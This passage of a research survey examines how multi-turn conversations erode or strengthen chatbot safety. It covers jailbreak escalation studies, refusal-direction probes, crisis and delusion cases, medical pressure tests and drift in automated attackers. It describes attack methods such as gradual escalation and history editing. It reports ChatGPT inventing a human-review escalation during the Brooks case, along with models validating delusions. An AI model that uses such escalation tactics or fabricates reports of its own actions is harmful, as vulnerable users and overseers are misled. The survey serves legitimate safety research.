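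The most likely explanation is that the attackers behaved differently. The survey's attacker could only reword its request after a refusal. The attacker in the long conversations followed up on the target's latest reply in every message, so it could build on whatever the target had conceded, and its messages grew milder over time. This is closer to gradual escalation than to repetition, though nobody planned it. If this is right, the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured supports the organisation hypothesis more than their description of it suggests. Running both kinds of attacker against the same targets, with the same judge, would settle the question.

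Repetition alone can still weaken other kinds of safe behaviour. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), scripted users with suicidal thoughts turned down a chatbot's referral to professional help up to ten times. The chatbot stopped making the referral at some point in 1,852 of 2,550 conversations. Some models persisted much longer, with Gemini 3.7 Flash continuing its referrals through an average of 9.94 refusals. Dropping advice a user has rejected is a smaller step than supplying content the model has refused to give, so this result doesn't contradict the survey.

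### Earlier turns that strengthen a refusal

The accumulation hypothesis implies that any earlier exchange makes the next refusal a little weaker. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found the opposite in several settings. In the door-in-the-face technique, which comes from social psychology, a person asks for too much, is turned down, and then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along. In the original 1975 field experiment, it raised agreement from 16.7% to 50%.

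Jordan tested the technique on nine commercial models in August 2026. The main test had 60 questions, each asking for a negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. The larger version of that question demanded a ranking of every such agency, presented as objective fact, with an insult for anyone who disagreed. The models mostly declined the smaller questions because they would have had to guess, not because an answer would be dangerous.

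Every model received every question ten times in each of four settings: alone, after the model had answered a factual question on the same subject, after a larger version of the question that the model was expected to refuse, and after a similarly excessive request on another subject. A reply counted as compliance only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it compliant. The table shows the share of questions the models answered. Its last column comes from a companion run, in which the rates for questions asked alone differed from those in the main run by at most about two points.

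| Target | Asked alone | After an answered factual question | After the larger version | After an excessive request on another subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
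| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | 2.0% |

One harmless exchange lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, which already rarely answered these questions, the drop could be due to chance. Jordan's design can't show why a factual answer has this effect. Perhaps the answer sets a neutral tone that a blunt opinion would break.

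An earlier refusal had no consistent effect across models. After an excessive request on another subject, compliance fell by 12 to 31 points on five models and rose clearly on two, Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. When the earlier request was a larger version of the same question, compliance more than doubled on Opus 5 but fell almost to zero on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had started from a similar rate. Model size doesn't explain these differences. Because the same history can have opposite effects on two leading models, a result about persistence on one company's model is weak evidence about another's.

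Every model complied more often after a larger version of the same question than after an excessive request on another subject. Jordan suggests that a model tends to continue the policy it stated in its previous reply, so the effect depends on what that refusal covered. For example, a model that has refused to rank all agencies as a matter of fact can still give one cautious opinion, but a refusal to write a harmful script also covers a shorter script, so asking for less doesn't help.

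A second test supports this distinction. It used 399 pairs of a model and a request from public test collections, choosing requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes granted. Most of the refused requests in these collections asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send. On these requests, no model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger version. Opus 5's earlier gain of 36.5 points became a loss of 13.3 points, although with only 30 requests that loss could be chance.

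A harmless exchange also no longer strengthened refusals, since compliance after an answered factual question was about the same as without one, or slightly higher. An unrelated refusal still lowered compliance in every model with at least 20 requests. So the finding about harmless exchanges applies to opinion questions and can't be assumed for dangerous ones, while the finding that a refusal tends to lead to further refusals extends beyond opinion questions. However, the second test left out the most clearly harmful requests, and both tests had only one exchange before the request being measured.

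Jordan also cites earlier evidence that one refusal makes later refusals more likely. In tests by Singhania and colleagues (2025), the attack success rate was 54.7% overall but 6.6% in conversations that began with a refusal. Much of that difference may come from the requests, since a model that refuses a request at once would probably refuse it later too. Wei and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by inserting example refusals into the prompt themselves, and fewer attacks succeeded. Examples of compliance have the opposite effect, which Anil and colleagues (2024) showed by placing hundreds of them in a single long prompt.

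These findings may explain why repetition achieved so little in the survey. Each time an attacker repeats a refused request, another refusal is added to the conversation history, and for most models each refusal probably makes the next one more likely. Attackers avoid this buildup when they first get a few harmless answers.

### What changes inside the target

Several researchers explain all this by saying that earlier turns change the target's internal state. The state at turn $t$ is the set of internal vectors that the target computes from the history and the latest message, $z_t = f(H_{t-1}, q_t)$. In their account, a boundary separates states that lead to refusal from states that lead to compliance, and earlier turns can move the state across it even when the latest message stays the same.

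*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a change in Llama-3-8B and in a version with extra training against harmful output. In earlier tests, the extra training had reduced the average success rate of single-message attacks to 3.8%. It helped far less against gradual escalation. In conversations of up to ten turns, an automated attacker succeeded in 54% of attempts against the version with extra training and 64% against the original.

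The researchers then studied five successful conversations in detail. They kept the words of the final, harmful reply fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model read along with it:

1. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from harmless text by the model's internal vectors. Its training examples came from 4,800 single exchanges, half of them harmful.
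2. They gave the model the final reply with only the message that had directly prompted it, and the probe labelled each token of the reply.
3. They added the previous exchange, then the one before that, and so on back to the start, and repeated the labelling each time.

As the conversation history grew, the probe generally labelled fewer tokens of the same reply as harmful. The sharpest drop usually came with the first added exchange. When a blunt statement of the attacker's objective replaced the conversation before the reply, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose substantially. Since the reply itself never changed, the difference must come from the text before it.

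Two further variations show which parts of that text matter. In one, the researchers put the entire conversation into a single user message. The results were nearly identical, so the division into turns and the markers identifying which passages the model wrote made almost no difference. In the other, they hid the model's earlier replies. This raised the probe's harmfulness reading of the final reply in some conversations and changed it little in others, where the user's messages apparently accounted for most of the effect.

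This complicates the idea that a model gives way to stay consistent with its earlier answers. The content of those answers can influence the next reply, but whether the model treats them as its own seems to matter little. The same may be true of refusals, but Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test that.

Five conversations with one small model from 2024 are a narrow basis for any general claim, and all five were successful attacks, with no failed ones for comparison. The probe labelled more than 99% of single exchanges correctly but was not trained on long conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that it may respond to some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations. A more harmless label may also be reasonable in context, since the same paragraph can belong in a history lesson or in a manual.

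*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changing the conversation history also changes the target's behavior. Its test framework, STAR, leads a target through up to seven turns. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 3 models failed on 74% to 96% of STAR's harmful requests. These models are now old, and STAR replaces earlier refusals in the history with neutral text, so the rates don't describe an ordinary chat with a current model.

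Removing the conversation history from the procedure lowered Llama-3-8B's failure rate by 25.5 points, more than any other single change. The STAR researchers conclude that the failures fundamentally depend on accumulated history. But the full procedure had succeeded on 94% of these requests, so the model still failed on more than two thirds of them without any history. The wording and framing of the individual messages were therefore enough to cause most of the failures, though history contributed a good deal.

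In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the final message of the STAR conversations fixed and edited what came before it. Compliance fell when they shuffled the earlier passages, shortened them or inserted a refusal. A refusal lowered compliance most when it came late in the conversation or replaced the opening passage.

The inserted refusals are the best evidence here that the content of a history can change a target's behaviour. Dilution of attention, discussed in the previous section, should have the opposite effect, because an inserted refusal makes the history longer and so should weaken the target further. The results of shuffling and shortening are harder to interpret. A disordered conversation may confuse the model, and a confused answer gets a low harmfulness score even if the model is no more inclined to refuse. The target also complied more when it could see only the last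 passage than when it could see the last two, so more history didn't always increase compliance.

The STAR researchers also measured the target's internal state. They relied on Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found a direction in a model's internal vectors that is closely tied to refusal. The projection of a vector $h$ onto that direction is $h \cdot \hat{r}$, where $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and it is large when the model is about to refuse. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, the projection was 2.35 for the original harmful request. During a STAR conversation, it was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

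About 94% of the drop had already happened at the first turn, before any real history existed, although the paper presents it as a steady drift away from refusal. The drop must therefore have come mainly from the new wording and framing of the request. Accumulated history can explain only the remaining decline from 0.13 to about zero. The paper also notes that ordinary harmless conversations have low projections, so a low value doesn't mean that a safeguard has broken. It may only mean that nothing in the text looks like a reason to refuse.

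The idea of a changing state fits nearly every result in this section, including those in which history strengthened a refusal. But because it fits both stronger and weaker refusals after the fact, it can't be used to predict which to expect. It would become a theory of refusal if a measurement at turn 3 could predict which conversations will fail by turn 7, but neither study reports such a prediction.

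## Long conversations with distressed, deluded or insistent users

Most people who talk to a chatbot for hours aren't trying to get past its safeguards. They may be in crisis or convinced of something untrue, or they may just keep asking until they get an answer. Responding safely to these users often takes more than refusing. The model may have to refer someone to a crisis line or decline to confirm a delusion. Models often do worse in conversations than on single messages, even though a long history gives them more warning signs to work with.

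### OpenAI's statements and tests

OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long interactions than in short ones, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages over a long period it gives an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happens or after how many messages.

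OpenAI made the statement in August 2025, while a lawsuit was making headlines. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports that Maria and Matt Raine, a California couple, allege that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI has denied responsibility in a wrongful death suit involving a US teenager and said that ChatGPT encouraged the user to seek help. The company's general statement about long conversations doesn't depend on how a court judges such allegations.

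In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. It had assembled these conversations from real-world scenarios and chosen the ones most likely to make a model fail. OpenAI doesn't state in the text how many turns the conversations had, or whether the 95% refers to single replies or whole conversations. If 5% of replies failed independently of each other, only 36% of 20-turn conversations would be free of failures.

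OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported even larger gains on delusions and emotional dependence. On conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92.6% for the October version. On unhealthy emotional dependence, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. OpenAI built both tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low starting scores aren't typical of ordinary use. A new model would also score somewhat higher on such cases even if it were no safer overall, because some of the old failures happened by chance.

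Other measurements suggest that much of the improvement was real. OpenAI estimated that undesired replies on mental health fell by 65% in actual ChatGPT traffic, and clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies. But the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies, so small differences between scores mean little. These conversations are also rare. About 0.15% of weekly users have one with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

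OpenAI's later tests focus on whether the model connects earlier messages with a later one that looks harmless by itself. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an update improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the underlying rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar tests, in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and reports significant gains on all of them. Neither text gives the length of the conversations.

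### Single messages and conversations in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic publishes scores for both single messages and whole conversations about suicide and self-harm. Single messages no longer separate its models well. The Claude 4.5 models already responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of clearly risky requests, Anthropic reports. Conversations still do. The table shows the rates in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, first for the models without a system prompt and then with the one that claude.ai uses:

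| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (± 14) | not available there |

As in the child safety tests, the number of replies can hardly explain the gap, though harder material may explain part of it. At 99.3% per reply, it would take 73 independent replies to bring the share of flawless conversations down to 60%. Anthropic doesn't state how many turns these conversations had.

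The margins of error are wide, and if they are ordinary 95% margins, Fable 5.1's score comes from only about 50 conversations and the differences between the models could be chance. The system prompt had an effect much larger than the margins. The same model scored 60% without those instructions and 94% with them, so a developer can correct much of the weakness with a page of text. Fable 5.1 is also no longer the latest version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November.

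A conversation can fail even if the model never gives dangerous instructions. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, or validated a user's fears about seeking help, though always in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. One such remark does limited damage, but a model that keeps agreeing with a user for weeks can do much more.

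### The Brooks transcripts

Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT in the spring of 2025 are an unusually well-documented example. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts, which contain more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical vulnerabilities in the internet. It also treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die. Brooks later told OpenAI that ChatGPT had urged him to warn the National Security Agency and encouraged him to build a tractor beam.

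When Brooks realised that none of it was true, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When Brooks asked whether that was true, it said that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had added a manual one. A few hours later he asked about the report's status, and ChatGPT said that several critical flags had been submitted and the case was marked for human review. ChatGPT had made this up. It can't start a human review or see automatic flags, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which responded with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored.

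Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Software could therefore have detected the problem from the text. This finding doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI received a warning during the conversation.

One case can prove that a failure of this kind is possible and show in detail how it unfolded, but it can't show how common such failures are, since the transcripts drew attention because things had gone so wrong. Showing that length was the cause would also require similar transcripts of long conversations in which the user's beliefs stayed grounded.

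The size of the transcripts counts against the simplest explanation. A million words is roughly 1.3 million tokens, more than a million-token context window can hold, so ChatGPT can't have read the whole exchange before its final replies. Recent messages, stored memories and Brooks's own retelling must have carried the story forward, which suggests that the content of the history mattered more than its size.

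### How unsupported premises build up

The exchange about the report to OpenAI shows on a small scale how a false premise can grow. ChatGPT's first claim had no basis, and each later answer added details that fitted the one before. In a delusional conversation, the premise usually comes from the user, and the process runs like this:

1. The user asserts something without evidence, such as having found a flaw that threatens the whole internet.
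2. The model agrees, perhaps adding a reason of its own.
3. The agreement becomes part of the history, and the model's next reply takes it as given.
4. The user, who may see the agreement as a second opinion, makes a bolder claim.

The mistake is to count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose the odds that the user has found such a flaw are 1 to 1,000, and that hearing one person assert it should double them, to 1 to 500. The model's agreement adds no information, because the model has checked nothing. But if every assertion and every agreement doubles the odds, they reach about even after five exchanges and about 1,000 to 1 after ten.

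The example only illustrates the logic, since language models don't literally calculate odds this way. But it fits earlier findings, such as models' tendency to keep building on their own wrong answers in split tasks. It also separates the effect of accumulated premises from the effect of length alone. Ten turns about cooking would leave the odds at 1 to 1,000, but every added token would dilute attention further, whatever the topic.

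A direct test would put the same delusional message at the end of three histories of equal length. In one the model has agreed with the user, in another it has politely disagreed, and in the third they have discussed something else. If only the first history made the model more likely to agree with the message, the cause would be the premises it had already accepted, whereas if all three did, the cause would be the length of the conversation.

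According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI's tests typically use very long conversations that already contain undesired replies from past models. A new model's score therefore shows how well it recovers from a bad history, and a poor score could come from the length, the bad replies or both. Test results can also differ from results in ordinary use. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on the mental health test, while early measurements in live traffic suggested it did slightly better, though with low statistical confidence.

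In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues wrote nine synthetic personas and ran each through three 12-turn conversations. The chatbot received periodic grounding in one conversation, a safety persona once in another, and no intervention in the third. Two GPT-5 models then scored how far the chatbot had confirmed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

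Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). The $p$-value was 0.0078, close to the minimum of 0.0039 for this test with nine pairs, so the personas must have responded very consistently. The single safety persona did about as well as periodic grounding, differing by only 0.03 points, but with so few personas the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

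Since all 27 conversations had 12 turns, length can't explain the difference between the groups. But the pilot gave each conversation a single score, so it can't show whether agreement built up from turn to turn or was present from the start. The interventions might simply have made every reply more sceptical. The scoring may also be biased. Liu and colleagues hid the intervention prompts from the judges, but a simple classifier still guessed the group correctly from the chatbot's replies in 55.6% of cases, against 33.3% by chance.

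### Patients who keep asking

Research on medical questions has used larger samples but much shorter conversations. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 scenarios of three turns each. The user first describes a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they intend to treat it themselves and asks what to take. Two prewritten follow-ups then rephrase the request, for instance as a general question about what doctors prescribe. A reply counted as unsafe if it made the plan easier to carry out, for example by recommending a drug or dose, even if it also included a warning.

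Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 96.2%. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and two physicians who checked 400 of the 4,000 conversations reached the same label for 94.3% of replies.

Most of these failures came immediately. The hazard, meaning the share of still-safe conversations that failed at a given turn, was 53.7% at turn 2 and 16.6% at turn 3. The drop may not mean that models became firmer, because most conversations with the weakest models or in the scenarios most likely to cause failure had already failed. Of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at turn 2, 495 returned to a safe reply at turn 3.

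A question about what doctors prescribe for an abscess is usually harmless, but it is risky here because the user has already announced a plan to act on the answer alone. A model that answers may be giving the history too little weight rather than giving in to pressure. In the Brooks case, by contrast, ChatGPT gave earlier claims far too much weight. Jamil and Schmitt did not test the follow-up questions without the first exchange, so the data can't show whether the history made the models more compliant or they would have answered just as freely without it.

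Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, applied more pressure. They started from 466 risky patient questions and added three further messages in which the patient insists. In one version the messages were prewritten, and in another GPT-4o-mini wrote them during the conversation with instructions to obtain harmful medical information. The second version is closer to the persistent adversaries of the previous section than to a real patient. The table gives the share of unsafe replies in both medical studies:

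| Test | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, Jamil and Schmitt | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prewritten messages | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, live messages | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, live messages | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

The table also shows the minimum rate at which GPT-4.1-mini failed after a safe first answer. With live messages, 34.8% of its replies were unsafe at turn 1 and 78.8% at turn 4. So at least 44% of all conversations went from safe to unsafe, or about two thirds of those that started safely. This took little skill, since by Sheoran and Hao's count just over half of the patient's messages at turn 2 only restated the request.

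Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at almost the same rate but became safer at every turn, although it faced the same attacker model. It explicitly named the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth. The accumulated pressure apparently alerted Sonnet 4.5 to the manipulation but weakened the other model's resistance. Neither model had a system prompt, so a difference in training is the most likely cause. However, the judge saw only the latest message and reply, and might have labelled some exchanges differently if it had seen the whole conversation.

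## How automated attackers lose their objective

In the test by Sheoran and Hao, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer unsafe replies at every turn, probably because it detected the pressure. But the patient was also a language model, and it may have stopped pursuing its objective partway through. There is little direct evidence about attacker models, so much of what is known comes from models in harmless roles, such as hotel guests.

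### Drift after about 15 turns

Owiredu-Ashley found this problem while building an attacker by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 10,724 adversarial examples. In preliminary conversations of up to 30 turns, the attacker pursued its objective for about the first 15, then gradually adopted the target's polite, helpful tone. Between turns 20 and 30, it wrote messages with no harmful content, such as "Thank you for your thoughtful insights".

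The proposed explanation is that the attacker's training examples were hostile throughout, but as a conversation gets longer, the target's text makes up a growing share of the attacker's context. The target is polite even when it refuses, and the attacker continues in the same style. The two copies of Llama 2 influenced each other in a similar way.

Owiredu-Ashley doesn't report the number of preliminary conversations or how often the attacker drifted, so the figure of 15 turns is an informal observation of one attacker. The explanation that the attacker lacked practice with long conversations is also untested. The paper describes the training examples as single-turn, but its list of data sources includes a generator of multi-turn attacks. If many of these attacks ended up in the training set, lack of practice explains less of the drift.

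For the main study, Owiredu-Ashley reduced the limit from 30 turns to 10 and told the attacker to stay on its objective. Drift had previously appeared only after turn 10, so the study can't show whether the instruction works.

### Fifteen conversations with leading models

The 15 conversations of the main study ended as follows:

| Target | Conversations | Successful attacks | Turn of success | Turns in all |
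|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 42 |

Three of the four successes came at turn 1, and all three judges gave those replies the highest score. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at turn 1 and complied at turn 2, after the attacker presented the request differently. On average, the successes came at turn 1.25. The other 11 conversations ran to turn 10 without a success.

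In those 11 conversations, the scores varied at first and then settled at 1 or 2, the two grades of refusal, by turns 6 to 10. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the targets detected the persistent intent and refused more firmly, which would fit Jordan's finding that one refusal tends to lead to another. This pattern is the opposite of the steep early decline that Salmani and Lewis saw in smaller models.

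The low scores may also reflect attacker drift. The judges' scale has no value for a turn in which the attacker asked for nothing harmful, so the judges would probably have put a friendly reply to a friendly message at the bottom of the scale too. Drift had appeared only after about 15 turns, so it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the study did not score the attacker's messages, and Owiredu-Ashley withheld them from publication to prevent misuse, so readers can't check how much drift contributed.

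The sample is also tiny. The attacker succeeded twice as often against Claude as against either of the other two targets, but the difference is a single conversation. If 20% of such conversations normally failed between turns 3 and 10, there would still be a 9% chance of seeing no failures in 11. Those 11 were also the harder cases, because every conversation that failed early had already ended. Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations but dropped the plan because of the cost.

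### Turns lost to the attacker's own refusals

An attacker model can also refuse to write the harmful message. In early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests, so Owiredu-Ashley trained a separate attacker. Even that attacker refused three times in the main study, always in conversations with Gemini. When the attacker refuses, the target receives no message but the turn still counts towards the limit, which makes the target look more resistant than it is.

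The size of the distortion depends on how often the attacker refuses. Suppose that every message it does send has a 10% chance of success:

| Share of turns the attacker refuses | Attack success rate after ten turns |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 7% | 62% |
| 85% | 14% |

The middle row is close to Gemini's case. The paper describes the loss as three of ten possible turns, but its averages imply 41 turns over the five conversations. The loss was therefore about 7%, too little to change the comparison between targets much. In the bottom row, a target that would fail in most conversations appears to resist in six out of seven, which shows why an ordinary safety-trained model can make a poor attacker.

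An automated attacker may fail to attack because of a technical failure rather than a refusal. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) studied 400 runs in which models tried to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. An earlier draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet, but a later audit found that all 91 reported refusals were capacity failures in Anthropic's API. None of the four models refused because of the content, though they were told the task was an authorised security test, which makes refusal less likely.

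Drift distorts the results in the same way as refusals, except that the loss grows with the length of the conversation. Let $a_t$ be the share of attackers still pursuing the objective at turn $t$, and $h_t$ the chance that a message from one of them succeeds. If messages from the others never draw out an unsafe reply, the measured hazard is $a_t \times h_t$. In this invented example, the target weakens throughout:

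| Turn | Attackers still on task | Chance that an on-task message succeeds | Measured hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 4% | 4.0% |
| 15 | 90% | 6% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 40% | 7% | 2.8% |
| 30 | 10% | 9% | 0.9% |

By turn 30 the target is more than twice as easy to break as at turn 5, but the measured hazard has fallen by more than three quarters. A tester who recorded only the last column would conclude that the target had become safer.

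### Negotiating agents that take the other side's role

The largest study of models losing their roles is *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), in which pairs of agents, a buyer and a seller, negotiated over hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each agent had its own instructions and tools, and a private scoring rule that defined its goal. The study covered 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations. An agent was echoing if it abandoned its assigned role and began to speak or decide like its partner. In one conversation, the hotel agent offered a room with late checkout, and the customer agent replied as if it were the hotel, "I've saved that offer for you."

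Echoing occurred in about 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates and GPT-5 the lowest. Reasoning before each reply made little difference. The rate averaged 32.8% for reasoning models and 37.7% for the others, and more reasoning effort didn't lower it further. An explicit instruction to represent only the customer's interests didn't eliminate echoing either, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in more than 60% of conversations.

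These rates depend partly on which model judges the conversations. GPT-4o, which labelled them, agreed with human reviewers in 91.1% of 150 cases. But on another sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% of conversations, while GPT-4.1 found it in 46.2%. The ranking of models is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

The most effective remedy was to make each agent state its role in a separate field alongside every message, which lowered the echoing rate to 9%. Shekkizhar and colleagues tried this only with GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models failed to combine tools with structured replies. Several of the GPT models had rarely echoed before the change, so comparing the 9% with the overall average of about a third overstates the remedy's effect.

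Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. The paper limits each agent to 12 turns, but its notation numbers every message from either agent. If the average uses that numbering, echoing began around the fourth exchange rather than the eighth.

Shekkizhar and colleagues report that echoing becomes more likely as a conversation goes on, but length may not be the only reason. Most of these negotiations ended before turn 10, and someone usually confirms the deal in the last few turns. A customer agent that summarises a booking can easily slip into the language of hotel staff, however long the conversation has been. Stretching the same negotiation over more turns would show whether echoing depends on the turn number or on closing the deal.

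Negotiating agents are only indirect evidence about attackers. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that their negotiations are not adversarial, since a better room at a higher price can suit both sides. A seller is also trying to reach a deal, whereas the target in a safety test keeps refusing. Most importantly, an agent can lose its role without losing its objective. The researchers looked for echoing only in the roughly 93% of negotiations that ended in a deal, so the echoing customers they found still got a room, though perhaps on poor terms. An attacker could likewise change its tone and keep its aim, as may have happened when Salmani and Lewis's attackers grew milder while their targets kept refusing.

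In both situations, a model trained as an assistant has to play someone else. *ISE* (2026), which describes a way to generate training conversations for computer-using agents, attributes role drift in simulated users to this training. The negotiations support that explanation, because customers lost their roles more often than sellers, whose job is closer to an assistant's. An attacker's role is further from an assistant's than a customer's is, so attackers may be more prone to drift.

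Owiredu-Ashley built the drifting attacker from Llama-3.1-70B, which echoed in only 9.1% of negotiations, less often than many larger models. The attacker's extra training may have made it less stable. The negotiations also ended before the attacker began to drift, so the two results don't conflict.

### Simulated users that lose their place

Developers of ordinary assistants have the same problem with simulated users whose goals are harmless. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) described how these users stray from their goals over several turns. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when the goal is long and exact.

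In their test, a model plays a traveller who has to make several bookings in a fixed order. The instructions might say to try three days for a hotel, then try a list of trains, and take a taxi if every train is full. The software decides in advance which attempts succeed, and the assistant makes almost no mistakes, so nearly every deviation comes from the simulated traveller. The test has 500 such tasks with 11 to 38 steps each.

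The smallest model, with 32 billion parameters, completed 25% of the tasks exactly as instructed. Two models with 70 and 235 billion parameters completed 81% on average, and one with 671 billion completed 85%. Teja and colleagues had a judge model label the errors made by Qwen3 235B. Half were goal drift, in which the traveller skipped a step, gave up on an option too early or did things in the wrong order.

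Longer tasks had lower completion rates, but this could happen even if the traveller didn't become more forgetful as the conversation went on. A model that follows each step with 99% reliability would complete about 90% of 11-step tasks and 68% of 38-step tasks.

Teja and colleagues also tried several memory aids on Qwen3 235B:

| What the simulated traveller received or kept | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
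| Instructions only | 72.6% |
| Instructions repeated at every turn | 64.2% |
| A written summary of progress | 80.0% |
| A list of options tried and remaining, without their outcomes | 35.0% |
| A record of attempts and outcomes, with reasoning about the next step | 93.2% |

Repeating the goal made the results worse. The model had evidently lost track of its progress rather than forgotten its task. This matters for safety tests, which commonly remind the attacker of its task as a precaution. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for agents, gives its simulated attacker the objective and the current turn number at every turn. Such reminders may still work better for attackers than for travellers, because a harmful objective often fits in one sentence, while the travel instructions ran to about 929 words. Even the best memory aid lowered the smallest model's completion rate, from 25.2% to 16.8%.

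The traveller's performance also depended on how the assistant replied. Qwen3 235B completed 62.8% of the tasks when the assistant said only which booking had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when the assistant restated the details of the attempt. In a safety test, the target takes the assistant's place. A target that restates the request when it refuses could help the attacker keep track of its task, so it could score differently from an equally safe target that simply refuses. None of these experiments tested this with attackers.

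### How many of the attacker's messages matter

An attacker that drifts at turn 15 does less damage to a test if successful attacks depend on only a few messages. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how many are needed. They took conversations in which an attack had made progress, removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the remaining ones, word for word, in a new conversation. The target wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that brings the attack as far as the full series did:

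$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_{j,k} \geq v_j - \epsilon\}$$

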